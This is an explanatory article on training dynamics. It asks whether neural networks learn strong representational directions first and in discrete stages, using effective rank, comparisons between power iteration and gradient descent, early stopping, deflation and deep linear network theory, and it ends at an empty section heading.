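# Do neural networks learn dominant structure in stages, and what does that mean for monitoring their representations?

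## What it means for structure to be dominant and for learning to be staged

An open question in training dynamics, the study of how a neural network changes while it learns, is the order in which the network learns the regularities in its data. Some regularities are strong, meaning they account for much of the variation between examples, and others are weak. A network might learn the strong ones first and add the rest later, or it might begin with a mixture of many and settle on a few. Either could happen gradually or in distinct steps. Researchers have reported all of these patterns in one network or another, and they disagree partly because they measure different things.

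### Training, loss and activations

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output through a sequence of layers. The loss is a number that measures how poor the outputs are on a set of examples. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss is usually the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

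Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step computes the gradient, the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little in the opposite direction. The learning rate sets the size of the move. Training usually starts from random weights and, for a large model, takes hundreds of thousands of steps.

For each input, a layer produces a list of d numbers, called its activations. This list is a vector, or a point in d-dimensional space, and it is the layer's representation of the input.

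### Directions and their strength

If we feed ten thousand passages to a language model and record one layer's vector for each, we get a cloud of ten thousand points. The cloud usually stretches a long way in some directions and hardly at all in others.

The covariance matrix describes this shape. To compute it, we put the vectors into a matrix F with one row per input (M rows, d columns) and subtract the average row from every row. The covariance matrix is then FᵀF/M. Its eigenvectors are d perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance of the cloud along direction i. A direction is dominant if its eigenvalue is much larger than the others.

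Singular values play a similar role for matrices that need not be square or symmetric, such as a layer's weights. A weight matrix maps each of a set of perpendicular input directions to an output direction and scales it by a factor called the singular value. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are the squared singular values of the centred F, divided by M.

The data also have strong and weak directions. In the theory of linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between their layers, the relevant matrix is the correlation between inputs and desired outputs, and each pair of its singular vectors is called a mode. The word "dominant" is therefore unclear unless we specify the matrix. A direction can dominate the activations without dominating the weights, so *Logic Before Language* (2026) uses one set of statistics for a model's activations and another for its weight matrices.

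Dominant directions can also be less useful than weak ones. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) deleted directions from the representations of several public language models. When Pythia-1B kept only its ten strongest directions, its score on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 0.838 to 0.225. With those ten removed and all the others kept, it scored 0.849, so the weaker directions were enough for this test.

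### Effective rank

The ordinary rank of a matrix counts the directions with any strength at all. For activations this is close to useless, because a trace of noise gives every direction some variance and the rank comes out as d. Roy and Vetterli proposed a real-valued extension in *The Effective Rank* (2007). Let pᵢ be the share of the total variance that lies along direction i, that is, λᵢ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. Then

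effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The negated sum is the entropy of the shares. It is low when one share is large and high when the shares are even, and its exponential gives something like a count of directions.

If a three-dimensional cloud has variance shares of 1/3 in each direction, each direction contributes −(1/3) ln(1/3), or 0.366. The total is ln 3, or 1.099, and its exponential, the effective rank, is exactly 3. If the shares are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the contributions are 0.095, 0.150 and 0.150, the total is 0.394, and the effective rank is about 1.5. The ordinary rank is 3 in both cases. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which also uses effective rank, notes that it equals 1 when one eigenvalue carries all the variance and d when all d eigenvalues are equal.

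Real models fall well within these limits. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, measured Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with d = 1,024. In its last layer, the strongest direction held about 13 per cent of the variance and the effective rank was about 193. An alternative version of effective rank, computed from singular values instead of eigenvalues, was 771 for the same layer.

Effective rank does not depend on the overall scale of the activations, so doubling every activation leaves it unchanged. It gives a number of directions but does not identify them, so it could stay the same even if the network replaced every direction with a new one.

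### Three claims that can come apart

The statement that networks learn dominant structure in stages contains three claims. The first, about order, is that a network learns strong directions before weak ones. The second, about discreteness, is that it learns them in separate steps. The third is that the number of directions in use either falls (concentration) or rises (expansion) during training.

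A network can learn structure in order of strength without learning it in stages. In the lazy regime, the weights move so little that the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) describes the representation in this regime as effectively fixed. The network fits the strong directions fastest, but it makes some progress on the weak ones from the first training step, so learning has no separate stages. The effective rank of the activations stays roughly constant.

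Learning can also happen in discrete stages without following an order of strength. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, point out that when one concept depends on another, the two must appear at different times. Their order then follows from the dependence, regardless of how strong each concept is.

A network that adds directions one at a time, strongest first, satisfies both claims, and the input-output map it learns expands as each direction is added. Its activations may change differently. If the starting weights are small and random, the first activations are small but spread over many directions, so their effective rank, which doesn't depend on scale, starts high. It drops when the first strong direction grows much larger than the others, then rises again as more directions grow. Even simple linear methods differ in whether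 they expand, since power iteration concentrates on a single direction as it runs, while gradient descent on a least-squares problem picks up more and more of them.

A stage is a period of training with one kind of change, separated from the next stage by a transition much shorter than the period itself. Plateaus, where the loss barely falls, are a familiar example when sharp drops separate them. A quantity that rises slowly through half of training and then slowly declines does not pass through stages in this sense, even if the literature calls the two halves phases.

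### Why a smooth loss curve settles none of them

In networks with very small starting weights, the loss curve alternates between long plateaus and sharp drops, a pattern that *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) reviews. The loss curve of a large language model is mostly smooth, but the model may still learn in stages.

A model can learn in sudden jumps even when its loss curve is smooth, because the loss is an average. Suppose a test set has 1,000 tokens, and the model goes from bad to good on each of them in a single jump, at 1,000 different moments. Each jump lowers the average by a thousandth of its total drop, so the curve looks like steady progress. Gradual improvement on every token could produce the same curve.

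Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, looked for such jumps in more than 110 training runs, with models of 290 million to 6 billion parameters. They fitted each token's loss with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with a high plateau, a drop and a low plateau, and took the middle of the drop as the moment the model learned that token. The drops had similar shapes once aligned. The researchers could reconstruct the slope of the total loss, which followed a smooth power law, from the spread of learning times and one shared shape for the drop. This is good evidence that a smooth total can hide localised learning. However, it concerns the model's outputs, and a jump in the prediction of one token need not correspond to the arrival of one direction in the representation. Fitting a sigmoid also allows only one main drop per token.

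That restriction matters if a single example draws on several skills. Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore divided the change in each example's loss into contributions from movement along particular directions in weight space. They tested this on a small model learning to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped examples by their plain loss curves, the groups matched the positions of the digits. Grouping by the divided curves also revealed the skill of carrying, which the plain curves did not show. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) had earlier described the same problem in masked language models, which fill in missing words. The ordinary validation loss looked gradual over a stretch in which phrase-level performance changed abruptly.

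The loss is also a poor guide to the claim about order, because a fall of 0.1 looks the same whether it came from a strong direction or a weak one. It can also miss changes in concentration. Li and colleagues followed two families of public models, Pythia and OLMo-2, and found that the loss fell almost without interruption while the effective rank of the last layer fell, rose and fell again.

### What public checkpoints make possible

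To study changes that the loss doesn't show, researchers need the weights saved at many points in a training run. Each saved copy is called a checkpoint, and for years developers released very few. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) compared the model suites then in common use in *Pythia* and counted 2 checkpoints per model for OPT, 8 for BLOOM and 30 for GPT-Neo.

Pythia is a suite of 16 language models with 154 checkpoints each. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and each size was trained twice, once on a large public text collection and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed. The checkpoints were saved at the start, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every thousand steps until training ended at step 143,000. For each version of the collection, all the models were trained on the same text in the same order, and researchers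 can use a public tool to reconstruct the text used at any step. If effective rank changes direction at some checkpoint, a researcher can check whether it does so at the same step in a larger model, and which text came just before. Researchers can also rerun part of the training with altered data. The Pythia team reran the last 7 per cent and the last 21 per cent of training with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, to see how this affected measures of gender bias.

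*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes OLMo-2, which the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) released with its training data, code, logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints. AI2's code repository, *OLMo*, lists models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, with checkpoints at least every 1,000 steps. The three smaller models trained on 4 to 5 trillion tokens in their main stage, compared with about 300 billion for Pythia.

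The start of training is harder to see in OLMo-2. AI2 later repeated the beginning of the 1B run and published a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for the first 37,000 steps, as *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*. The rerun starts from the same weights but does not match the original exactly, because training at this scale is not exactly repeatable. The only steps with checkpoints from both runs are 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, which suggests that the original 1B run has fewer early checkpoints than the repository's general description implies.

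Spacing limits what anyone can say about discreteness. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, a change that takes 50 steps and one that takes 900 can look equally sudden. In Pythia, 1,000 steps amount to about 2.1 billion tokens of text. Studies also choose among the available checkpoints according to their purpose:

- *Learning to Read Out* (2026) used 32 checkpoints from each Pythia run and placed 20 of them before step 10,000.
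- *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used eleven Pythia checkpoints from before step 1,000, but its series for OLMo-2 7B begins at step 1,000.
- *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) took about 20 checkpoints per model from up to the first trillion tokens, which suits slow changes in skill and would miss a brief event near the start.

In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) regard a finished model as a snapshot of the training process. They argue that developers who understand this process could predict where a run is heading and correct it midway, for example by changing the data before a model memorises sensitive text.

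Anyone monitoring a model's representations during training needs to know what healthy training looks like before deciding whether a rise or a fall in effective rank is the warning sign. Wang found that repeating a few training examples many times raised a model's loss on unseen text by 75 per cent while its effective rank nearly doubled. Someone watching only for falling rank would therefore have judged the most damaged model to be the healthiest.

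### Three positions

One position is that networks learn strong directions first and one at a time. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) derives this for a simple class of network, in which modes are learned in order of singular value, with long waits in between. A second position is that networks spread out first and concentrate later, which is how Li and colleagues interpret the record of Pythia and OLMo-2 after a short initial collapse. A third is that stages depend on the setup and the measure. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026), for instance, effective rank followed a different path in a model with random starting weights than in one that had already learned language when both were trained on time series.

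## Two iterative linear methods with opposite predictions

Power iteration and gradient descent on a least-squares problem both repeat the same step many times. Each method acts separately on the eigenvectors of a matrix, so we can calculate exactly how much of each eigenvector is present after any number of steps. Both favour eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, but power iteration gradually loses the weaker ones, while gradient descent gradually adds them.

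### Power iteration

Power iteration finds the dominant eigenvector of a matrix A, the one with the largest eigenvalue. The algorithm in KTH's *Iterative methods for sparse eigenvalue problems*, a set of university lecture notes, takes a starting vector v of length 1 and repeats two operations:

1. Multiply the vector by the matrix, w = Av.
2. Divide the result by its own length, v = w/‖w‖.

This works because the starting vector is a sum of components along the eigenvectors, and each multiplication by A multiplies the component along eigenvector i by its eigenvalue λᵢ. Rescaling changes the vector's length but not the proportions of its components, so each step multiplies the ratio of the second component to the first by λ₂/λ₁, which shrinks it. If the second eigenvalue is half the first, the error halves at every step; if it is 99 per cent of the first, halving the error takes about 69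 steps. The starting vector must also have some component along the dominant eigenvector, which a random vector almost certainly has.

Suppose the eigenvalues are 4, 2 and 1, and the starting vector has equal amounts of all three directions. The first step multiplies the amounts by 4, 2 and 1, so their squares are in the ratio 16:4:1, which gives the directions 76, 19 and 5 per cent of the squared length. After the second step the ratio is 256:16:1, and the direction with eigenvalue 4 has 94 per cent.

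If we treat these shares as variance shares, the effective rank starts at 3 and falls to 1.95, 1.28 and 1.09 after one, two and three steps. A cloud of points that starts equally wide in all three directions has the same effective ranks if we multiply every point by the matrix at each step. The cloud gets closer to a line with no plateau or sudden change, so its variance concentrates in one direction without stages.

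### Gradient descent on least squares

Least squares chooses the weights of a linear model to minimize the average squared error. This loss is shaped like a bowl, and its curvature along each eigenvector of the input covariance matrix is proportional to the corresponding eigenvalue. The loss therefore curves most in the directions where the inputs vary most.

Goh (2017), in *Why Momentum Really Works*, derives a closed formula for gradient descent on a bowl of this kind. Along an eigenvector with curvature λ, each step of size α multiplies the remaining error by 1 − αλ, regardless of what happens in the other directions. If the weights start at zero, the fraction of the correct weight that the model has learned after k steps is

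learned fraction = 1 − (1 − αλ)ᵏ

We use the same three values, 4, 2 and 1, as curvatures, with a correct weight of 1 in each direction and a step size of 0.1. Each step multiplies the remaining errors by 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, respectively. The table compares the two methods, listing the three directions from strongest to weakest. For gradient descent, we compute the effective rank from the squared weights.

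| Step | Power iteration: share of squared length (%) | Effective rank | Gradient descent: fraction learned (%) | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33, 33, 33 | 3.00 | 0, 0, 0 | undefined |
| 1 | 76, 19, 5 | 1.95 | 40, 20, 10 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 94, 6, 0.4 | 1.28 | 64, 36, 19 | 2.12 |
| 3 | 98, 1.5, 0.02 | 1.09 | 78, 49, 27 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 99.9, 0.1, 0 | 1.01 | 92, 67, 41 | 2.53 |
| 20 | 100, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 100, 99, 88 | 2.98 |

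When the weights start at zero, gradient descent and power iteration both begin by multiplying the vector of correct weights by the matrix, so they have the same effective rank after one step. Power iteration then repeatedly multiplies its current vector by the matrix, so the strongest direction keeps growing relative to the others. Gradient descent multiplies the remaining error by the matrix instead. Once the strongest direction is nearly correct, it has little error left, and the weaker directions catch up.

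The loss doesn't show much of this. By step 5 it has fallen by 92 per cent, but the model has learned only 41 per cent of the weakest direction, which accounts for most of the remaining loss.

Here, as in the lazy regime, gradient descent learns stronger directions faster, but not in stages. Progress along every direction is fastest at the first step and slows after that.

The order also depends on the step size. Goh points out that the step size with the fastest overall convergence makes the strongest and weakest directions converge at the same rate. In the example, this step size is 0.4. Each step then multiplies the size of the error by 0.6 in the strongest and weakest directions and by 0.2 in the middle one, so the middle direction converges first. Strong-first learning therefore needs steps that are small compared with the steepest curvature.

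The effective rank of the weights doesn't have to rise either. It ends at 3 because the correct weights are equal. If the correct weight in the weakest direction is 10 instead of 1, the effective rank falls from 1.71 after the first step to 1.12 at convergence, even though the model learns each direction at the same rate as before. The fraction learned in each direction depends on the data and the step size, while the final effective rank depends on the correct weights.

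### What an early stop leaves

If we stop power iteration after one step, we get a mixture that is 76 per cent the dominant direction and 24 per cent the other two. More steps would remove the weaker directions.

If we stop gradient descent early, the model has learned the strong directions but little of the weak ones, which it would have learned with more steps. The contrast is clearer when the curvatures are further apart. Goh uses curvatures of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 as an illustration. With a step size of 0.5, the model learns half of the strongest direction in 1 step, half of the middle one in 14 and half of the weakest in 139. After 40 steps, it has learned 100, 87 and 18 per cent of them, respectively.

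This assumes that the weights start at zero. If they started at random values, a model stopped at step 40 would have learned the strong directions, but its error in the weakest direction would still be 82 per cent of the initial value. Its weights would therefore still contain part of the random start.

### Early stopping as regularisation

Stopping gradient descent early can improve predictions on new data. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) reports that applied mathematicians used the idea in the 1970s and that neural network researchers had found it effective by 1989. Early stopping works much like ridge regression, a standard method that minimizes the average squared error plus a penalty, which is a constant c times the squared length of the weights. The penalty discourages fitting noise with large weights.

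Both methods keep a fraction of the ordinary least-squares solution in each direction. Ridge regression keeps λ/(λ + c), and gradient descent with very small steps keeps 1 − exp(−tλ), where t is the number of steps times the step size. Both fractions are close to 1 for strong directions and close to 0 for weak ones. Ali and colleagues match the two methods by setting c = 1/t, so longer training corresponds to a weaker penalty.

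The match is only approximate. Five steps of size 0.1 give t = 0.5, so c = 2. In the three-direction example, ridge regression then keeps 67, 50 and 33 per cent, compared with 92, 67 and 41 per cent for gradient descent. Ali and colleagues also found a penalty that reproduces gradient descent exactly, but its strength varies by direction, whereas ridge regression applies the same penalty to all directions. For these five steps, the exact penalty is 0.34 in the strongest direction, 0.97 in the middle one and 1.44 in the weakest.

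Even so, the two methods perform similarly. Ali and colleagues proved that the expected squared error of the stopped weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression, for any stopping time and any inputs. The same bound holds for predictions on the training inputs. For predictions on new inputs, they proved it only for the error averaged over correct weights that are equally likely to point in any direction.

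Ali and colleagues split the expected squared error by direction, which shows most clearly why to stop training early. The error in each direction comes from bias, the part of the correct weight that the model has not yet learned, and from noise that the model has fitted. Training to convergence removes the bias but leaves an error of σ²/(nλ) from fitted noise in each direction, where σ² is the variance of the noise in the targets and n is the number of examples. This error is largest in the weakest directions, where λ is small and the inputs vary too little to estimate the weight accurately.

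Take the curvatures 1, 0.1 and 0.01 again, and let σ²/n be 0.01. At convergence the noise contributes 0.01, 0.1 and 1 to the expected squared error, or 1.11 in total. Whether stopping at step 40 is a good idea depends on the correct weights:

- If they are 1, 1 and 0.1, the weakest direction carries mostly noise, and stopping at step 40 cuts the error from 1.11 to 0.14.
- If they are 1, 1 and 1, stopping at step 40 gives 0.81. This is still better than convergence, but training to step 140 would give 0.61, because the weakest direction now has something worth learning.

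Early stopping leaves out weak directions whether they carry noise or useful structure, so it helps most when they are mostly noise. Whether they are mostly noise in a real network has to be tested.

*Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) strengthened the earlier comparison with ridge regression. It proved that, under certain assumptions about the inputs and noise, the error of stopped gradient descent on new inputs is at most a constant multiple of ridge regression's, whatever the correct weights. In some problems gradient descent is much better, with an advantage that grows as a power of the number of examples. The filters suggest that this is because gradient descent learns strong directions more completely. When tλ is 10, it leaves 0.005 per cent of a strong direction unlearned, while ridge regression leaves 9 per cent.

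Wu and colleagues also found a case in which gradient descent does badly at every stopping time. The inputs have one strong direction and at least n² very weak ones, which together carry much more variance than the strong one. Gradient descent can use the weak directions to fit part of the signal that belongs to the strong direction, and its error falls no faster than n to the power −0.2, even if the targets contain no noise. Stochastic gradient descent, using each example once, achieves an error of order (log n)/n on the same problem. This case matters for arguments about dominant directions because a direction far stronger than each of the others can still be weak compared with all of them together. Wu and colleagues show that gradient descent again does at least as well as the stochastic version, up to a constant factor, when the eigenvalues fall quickly and without large gaps, as in a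 power law with exponent above 1.

Gradient descent still partly resembles ridge regression outside least squares. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) compares the weights that gradient descent passes through with those that ridge-style penalties produce, for smooth, convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with no separate valleys. The two sets of weights differ in length by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415, and in direction by at most 45 degrees. This is a loose match, and in logistic regression, a linear method for classification, the distance between them can grow without limit in the worst case.

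### Deflation

Power iteration finds only one direction. To find the next, we can subtract the first from the matrix and start again. Bosch and Greif, in *Numerical Solution of Linear Eigenvalue Problems*, describe deflation in general as breaking an eigenvalue problem into smaller ones. The version that Liao, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *On the Error-Propagation of Inexact Hotelling's Deflation for Principal Component Analysis*, analyse has three steps:

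1. Run power iteration, or another method, on the current matrix A to find its dominant direction v.
2. Estimate the eigenvalue as vᵀAv and subtract that amount along v, which gives the new matrix A − (vᵀAv)vvᵀ.
3. Repeat with the new matrix until there are as many directions as needed.

If the eigenvalues are 4, 2 and 1, the first subtraction leaves 0, 2 and 1. The direction with eigenvalue 2 is now dominant, so the next run of power iteration finds it. After another subtraction, only the direction with eigenvalue 1 remains.

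This method is fully staged because it finds directions one at a time, strongest first, with a sharp change between runs. The number of directions in use falls if we measure it in the current vector, which concentrates on one direction during each run, but rises if we count all the directions found so far, which grow from one to two to three across runs.

Stopping a run too early makes later runs less accurate, because the subtraction then removes the wrong direction. If we stop the first run after one step, when the vector is 76 per cent correct, and subtract it, the second direction is 53 per cent the original first direction and only 45 per cent the true second one, even when we run power iteration to convergence. If we stop the first run after three steps instead, the second direction is 94 per cent correct.

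Liao and colleagues derived limits on how far such errors can grow. If the eigenvalues are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and a general method is used to find each direction, the early errors may have to be almost factorially small to guarantee that the later directions are accurate. For power iteration they proved a milder limit, under which the errors grow at most exponentially. They also used deflation to group images of handwritten digits, and the groups matched the true digits better when each run had more steps. The limits describe the worst case, but they show that stopping one stage early can make later stages less accurate. In least squares the directions are independent, so stopping early does not carry errors from one direction to another.

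### Which assumptions a neural network breaks

Power iteration assumes that the matrix is fixed and that only rescaling limits a direction's growth. Least squares assumes that the inputs to the linear model are fixed. In a neural network, each layer receives its inputs from the layer below, and training changes both layers, so the curvature changes too. A direction that is weak at the start of training may be strong later.

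Fixed inputs also limit what we can learn about representations from least squares. In the example, the effective rank of the learned weights rose, not that of the inputs. If the inputs are the representation, as in the lazy regime, least squares predicts only an order of learning and no change in the representation.

A network with several layers cannot start with all its weights at zero either, because the gradient there is zero and training would never begin. This point is often a saddle point, where the loss is flat but decreases in some directions. In *Small random initialization is akin to spectral learning*, Stöger and Soltanolkotabi (2021) studied training that starts near such a point, with small random weights. Their model is trained to recover an unknown matrix M from a limited number of measurements. It represents M as UUᵀ, so its output depends on products of weights, as in a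 two-layer network.

With complete measurements, each gradient step adds a multiple of (M − UUᵀ)U to U. At first U is so small that UUᵀ is negligible, so the step amounts to multiplying U by I + αM, where I is the identity matrix and α is the step size. This is power iteration without the rescaling, and gradient descent takes this form because the weights multiply each other. With the eigenvalues 4, 2 and 1 and a step size of 0.1, the components of U along the three eigenvectors grow by factors of 1.4, 1.2 and 1.1 per step.

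As U grows, the term UUᵀ subtracts more from M of what the model has already fitted, much as deflation does, until the fitted directions stop growing. Training can therefore resemble all three methods in turn, and in deep linear networks this can make modes grow one after another. But the subtraction is gradual, and nothing forces the model to finish one direction before it starts the next. How distinct the stages are depends on the size of the starting weights and the gaps between the eigenvalues.

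Stöger and Soltanolkotabi divide training into three phases. U first aligns with the dominant directions of the matrix that the measurements provide, then moves away from the saddle points, and finally converges on M. They prove that this process closely recovers M if the starting weights are small enough, even when the model has far more weights than it needs. They note that theories based on the lazy regime, which need larger starting weights, do not recover M in this setting. The proof covers only one kind of matrix problem, but it shows that the starting scale can determine which linear method better predicts training.

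Another difference is that both linear examples use exact calculations, while neural network training usually estimates each gradient from a small batch of data, which adds noise to every step. Many training runs also use momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Goh shows that with enough momentum, the error in a direction oscillates as it shrinks, and how fast it shrinks depends on the momentum setting, not the eigenvalue. With a step size of 0.1 and a momentum of 0.9, all three directions in the example would shrink at the same long-run rate. The strongest would still move first, but the weakest would no longer fall further and further behind.

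## The view that strong directions are learned first, one at a time

The best case for this view comes from deep linear networks, which are linear networks with at least two layers of weights. Their weight matrices can be multiplied into a single matrix that gives the same output, so the extra layers change how the network learns without expanding what it can compute. Saxe, in *Précis of Deep linear neural networks*, therefore uses these networks to isolate the effect of depth. If a deep linear network learns in stages and a single-layer one does not, the stages must come from the extra layers.

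### How one mode grows

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training of a two-layer linear network exactly, for squared error and very small steps. They assumed uncorrelated inputs with equal variance. The input-output correlation matrix then contains everything about the data that affects training, and its singular vectors split the problem into separate modes. The strength s of a mode is its singular value.

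For one mode, let a be the weight from the mode's input direction to the hidden layer (the layer between input and output), and let b be the weight from the hidden layer to the mode's output direction. The product u = ab is the strength the network has learned so far, and its correct value is s. Gradient descent changes the two weights at the rates

da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

where t is the number of steps times the step size. Both rates depend on the remaining error, s − ab, but each also depends on the other weight. While b is close to zero, a hardly moves, however large the error is, and the same holds the other way round. Training therefore begins with a plateau.

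If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, and the equations combine into one:

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

While u is tiny, the right-hand side is almost 2su, so u grows exponentially at the rate 2s. As u approaches s, the error runs out and the growth stops. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

where u₀ is the starting value. The network has learned half of the mode when the second term in the denominator equals 1, which happens at

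half-time = (1/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1)

Doubling the strength s halves the factor in front of the logarithm and has little effect on the logarithm itself, so the learning time roughly halves. The network therefore learns stronger modes first.

By contrast, a single-layer network with the same inputs follows du/dt = s − u, so at time t it has learned the same fraction, 1 − e^(−t), of every mode, strong or weak. In the least-squares example, the order came from unequal input variances. The variances are equal here, and the order in the two-layer network comes from the correlation between inputs and outputs.

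The assumption of equal starting weights is not very restrictive, because the difference a² − b² stays constant throughout training. Two weights that start tiny are therefore almost equal in size by the time either is large. A second assumption, that the modes do not affect each other, fails for random starting weights. Saxe and colleagues tested how much this matters by simulating a network with 32 inputs, 32 hidden units and 1,000 outputs from small random weights. The modes followed the predicted curves closely, with some delay.

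### Smaller starting weights make clearer stages

The table applies the formula to modes of strength 4, 2 and 1. The transition is the time the network takes to go from 10 to 90 per cent of a mode's strength.

| Mode strength | Half-time, u₀ = 0.001 | Transition | Half-time, u₀ = 0.000001 | Transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.04 | 0.76 to 1.31 | 1.90 | 1.63 to 2.17 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 1.35 to 2.45 | 3.63 | 3.08 to 4.18 |
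| 1 | 3.45 | 2.35 to 4.55 | 6.91 | 5.81 to 8.01 |

With the larger u₀, each transition begins about when the previous one ends, and the last two overlap slightly, while the smaller u₀ leaves clear gaps between them. Reducing u₀ lengthens the wait before each transition but not the transition itself, which takes (ln 81)/(2s), or about 2.2/s, whatever the value of u₀.

The gaps grow slowly as u₀ shrinks, however, because they depend on its logarithm. Even at u₀ = 10⁻⁶, the gap before the weakest mode lasts 1.6 units of time, which is shorter than the mode's 2.2-unit transition. At u₀ = 10⁻¹², the gap lasts 5.1 units and the transition still lasts 2.2. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli show in the *Supplementary Information* to a later paper that the transition's share of the total time goes to zero as u₀ does, so learning is fully discrete only in that limit.

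### Saddle points

Each mode contributes (s − u)²/2 to the loss. In the example, the loss starts at 10.5, drops to 2.5 when the network learns the strongest mode, then to 0.5, and finally to zero. Each plateau corresponds to a saddle point.

The equations for a and b show where these points are. The gradient for a mode is zero if the network has learned it completely or if both of its weights are zero. With three modes, this gives eight combinations. The one with all three modes learned is the minimum, and the other seven are saddles. Training from small weights passes near only three of these saddles: those with no modes learned, only the strongest learned, and only the two strongest learned.

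According to the survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), every local minimum in a deep linear network is also a global one, whatever the number of layers, and every other point with zero gradient is a saddle. A plateau therefore only delays training in such a network, unless the weights start exactly on a saddle or on a path that leads into one.

If the hidden layer has fewer units than there are modes, the network cannot learn them all. Saxe and colleagues note that it converges on the strongest modes, as many as it has hidden units. Any other selection of modes is a saddle point of the loss.

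### Power iteration within a plateau

The S-shaped curve describes each mode separately, but a randomly initialized network starts with a mixture of all of them. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) examines how this mixture changes during the first plateau.

Suppose all the weights start at random values of size ε. As in Stöger and Soltanolkotabi's matrix problem, the output is at first too small to affect the error much, so training here amounts to continuous-time power iteration without rescaling. Along the singular vectors of mode k, the part of the weights in which the two layers agree grows as exp(sₖt), and the part in which they disagree shrinks. The second mode therefore shrinks relative to the strongest by a factor of exp((s₂ − s₁)t).

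The plateau ends when the strongest mode reaches a size of about 1, which takes a time of about ln(1/ε)/s₁. By then the second mode has grown from ε to

ε · exp(s₂ ln(1/ε)/s₁) = ε^(1 − s₂/s₁)

This is their Theorem 4, which also covers ties for the strongest mode. If the starting size ε is 0.01 and the second mode is half as strong as the first, the weights along the second mode have reached only 0.1, so the network is close to having learned a single direction. If the second mode is 90 per cent as strong, they have reached 0.63, and the two modes emerge almost together. Reducing 0.63 to 0.1 would require a starting size of 10⁻¹⁰. The gap between the strengths therefore matters as much as the starting size.

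A network with nearly rank-one weights behaves as if it had one hidden unit. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the weights of a linear network have exactly rank one, gradient descent with very small steps keeps them at rank one. Weights that are close to rank one stay close for a while, so the network approaches the best rank-one solution, which is the next saddle. The gradient from the first mode is almost zero there, and the process repeats with what remains of the correlation matrix. The strongest remaining mode grows fastest, raising the rank of the learned map from one to two.

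This resembles deflation, except that the network keeps training all its weights, so it can still correct an inaccurate first direction while it learns the second.

The example connects this to the two linear methods. The next table uses u₀ = 0.000001 and treats u as the variance of the hidden activations along each mode, which is correct for these inputs if their average is zero.

| Time | Learned strength of the three modes | Loss | Effective rank of hidden activations |
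|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 each | 10.50 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.003, 0.00005, 0.000007 | 10.49 | 1.11 |
| 2.5 | 3.97, 0.02, 0.0001 | 2.46 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 4.00, 1.99, 0.02 | 0.48 | 1.93 |
| 10 | 4.00, 2.00, 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.60 |

By time 1, the loss has fallen by only about 0.1 per cent, but the hidden activations have gone from an even mixture of three directions to little more than one. Power iteration describes this part of training. After that, the network adds directions, as gradient descent on least squares does, and the effective rank rises. The final effective rank is 2.60 instead of 3 because the modes have unequal strengths. Training therefore appears to concentrate the representation if it is measured only between times 0 and 1, but to spread it across more directions if measurement starts at time 2.5.

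*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* confirms the early change for large networks with random starting directions. The directions line up with those of the correlation matrix while the loss and the singular values stay the same, and the time this takes hardly depends on the scale of the starting weights, ρ. The loss begins to fall after a delay that grows with the logarithm of 1/ρ, so smaller starting weights postpone the fall until the alignment is nearly complete.

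### When there are many modes

The claim that directions are learned one at a time also has a limit in large networks. The simulations in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* include a task with 500 inputs and about 275 modes. At time t, the network has learned the modes stronger than ln(1/ρ)/2t, which is close to what the half-time formula predicts. As t grows, this threshold falls and the network learns weaker modes. With a few well-separated modes, it learns them one by one and the loss drops in steps, but as the number of modes grows without limit, the steps merge into a continuous decline.

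The half-time formula also indicates how far apart the strengths must be for transitions not to overlap. At u₀ = 0.000001, the next mode after one of strength 1 must be about 30 per cent weaker. Only about a dozen modes would fit between strengths 1 and 0.01 without overlapping, so with 275 modes, most transitions must overlap with several others. The network still learns the modes in order of strength, but not one at a time. If the modes are equally strong, only the first plateau remains, and if the random starting weights are large, the plateaus disappear.

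### Broad distinctions before fine ones

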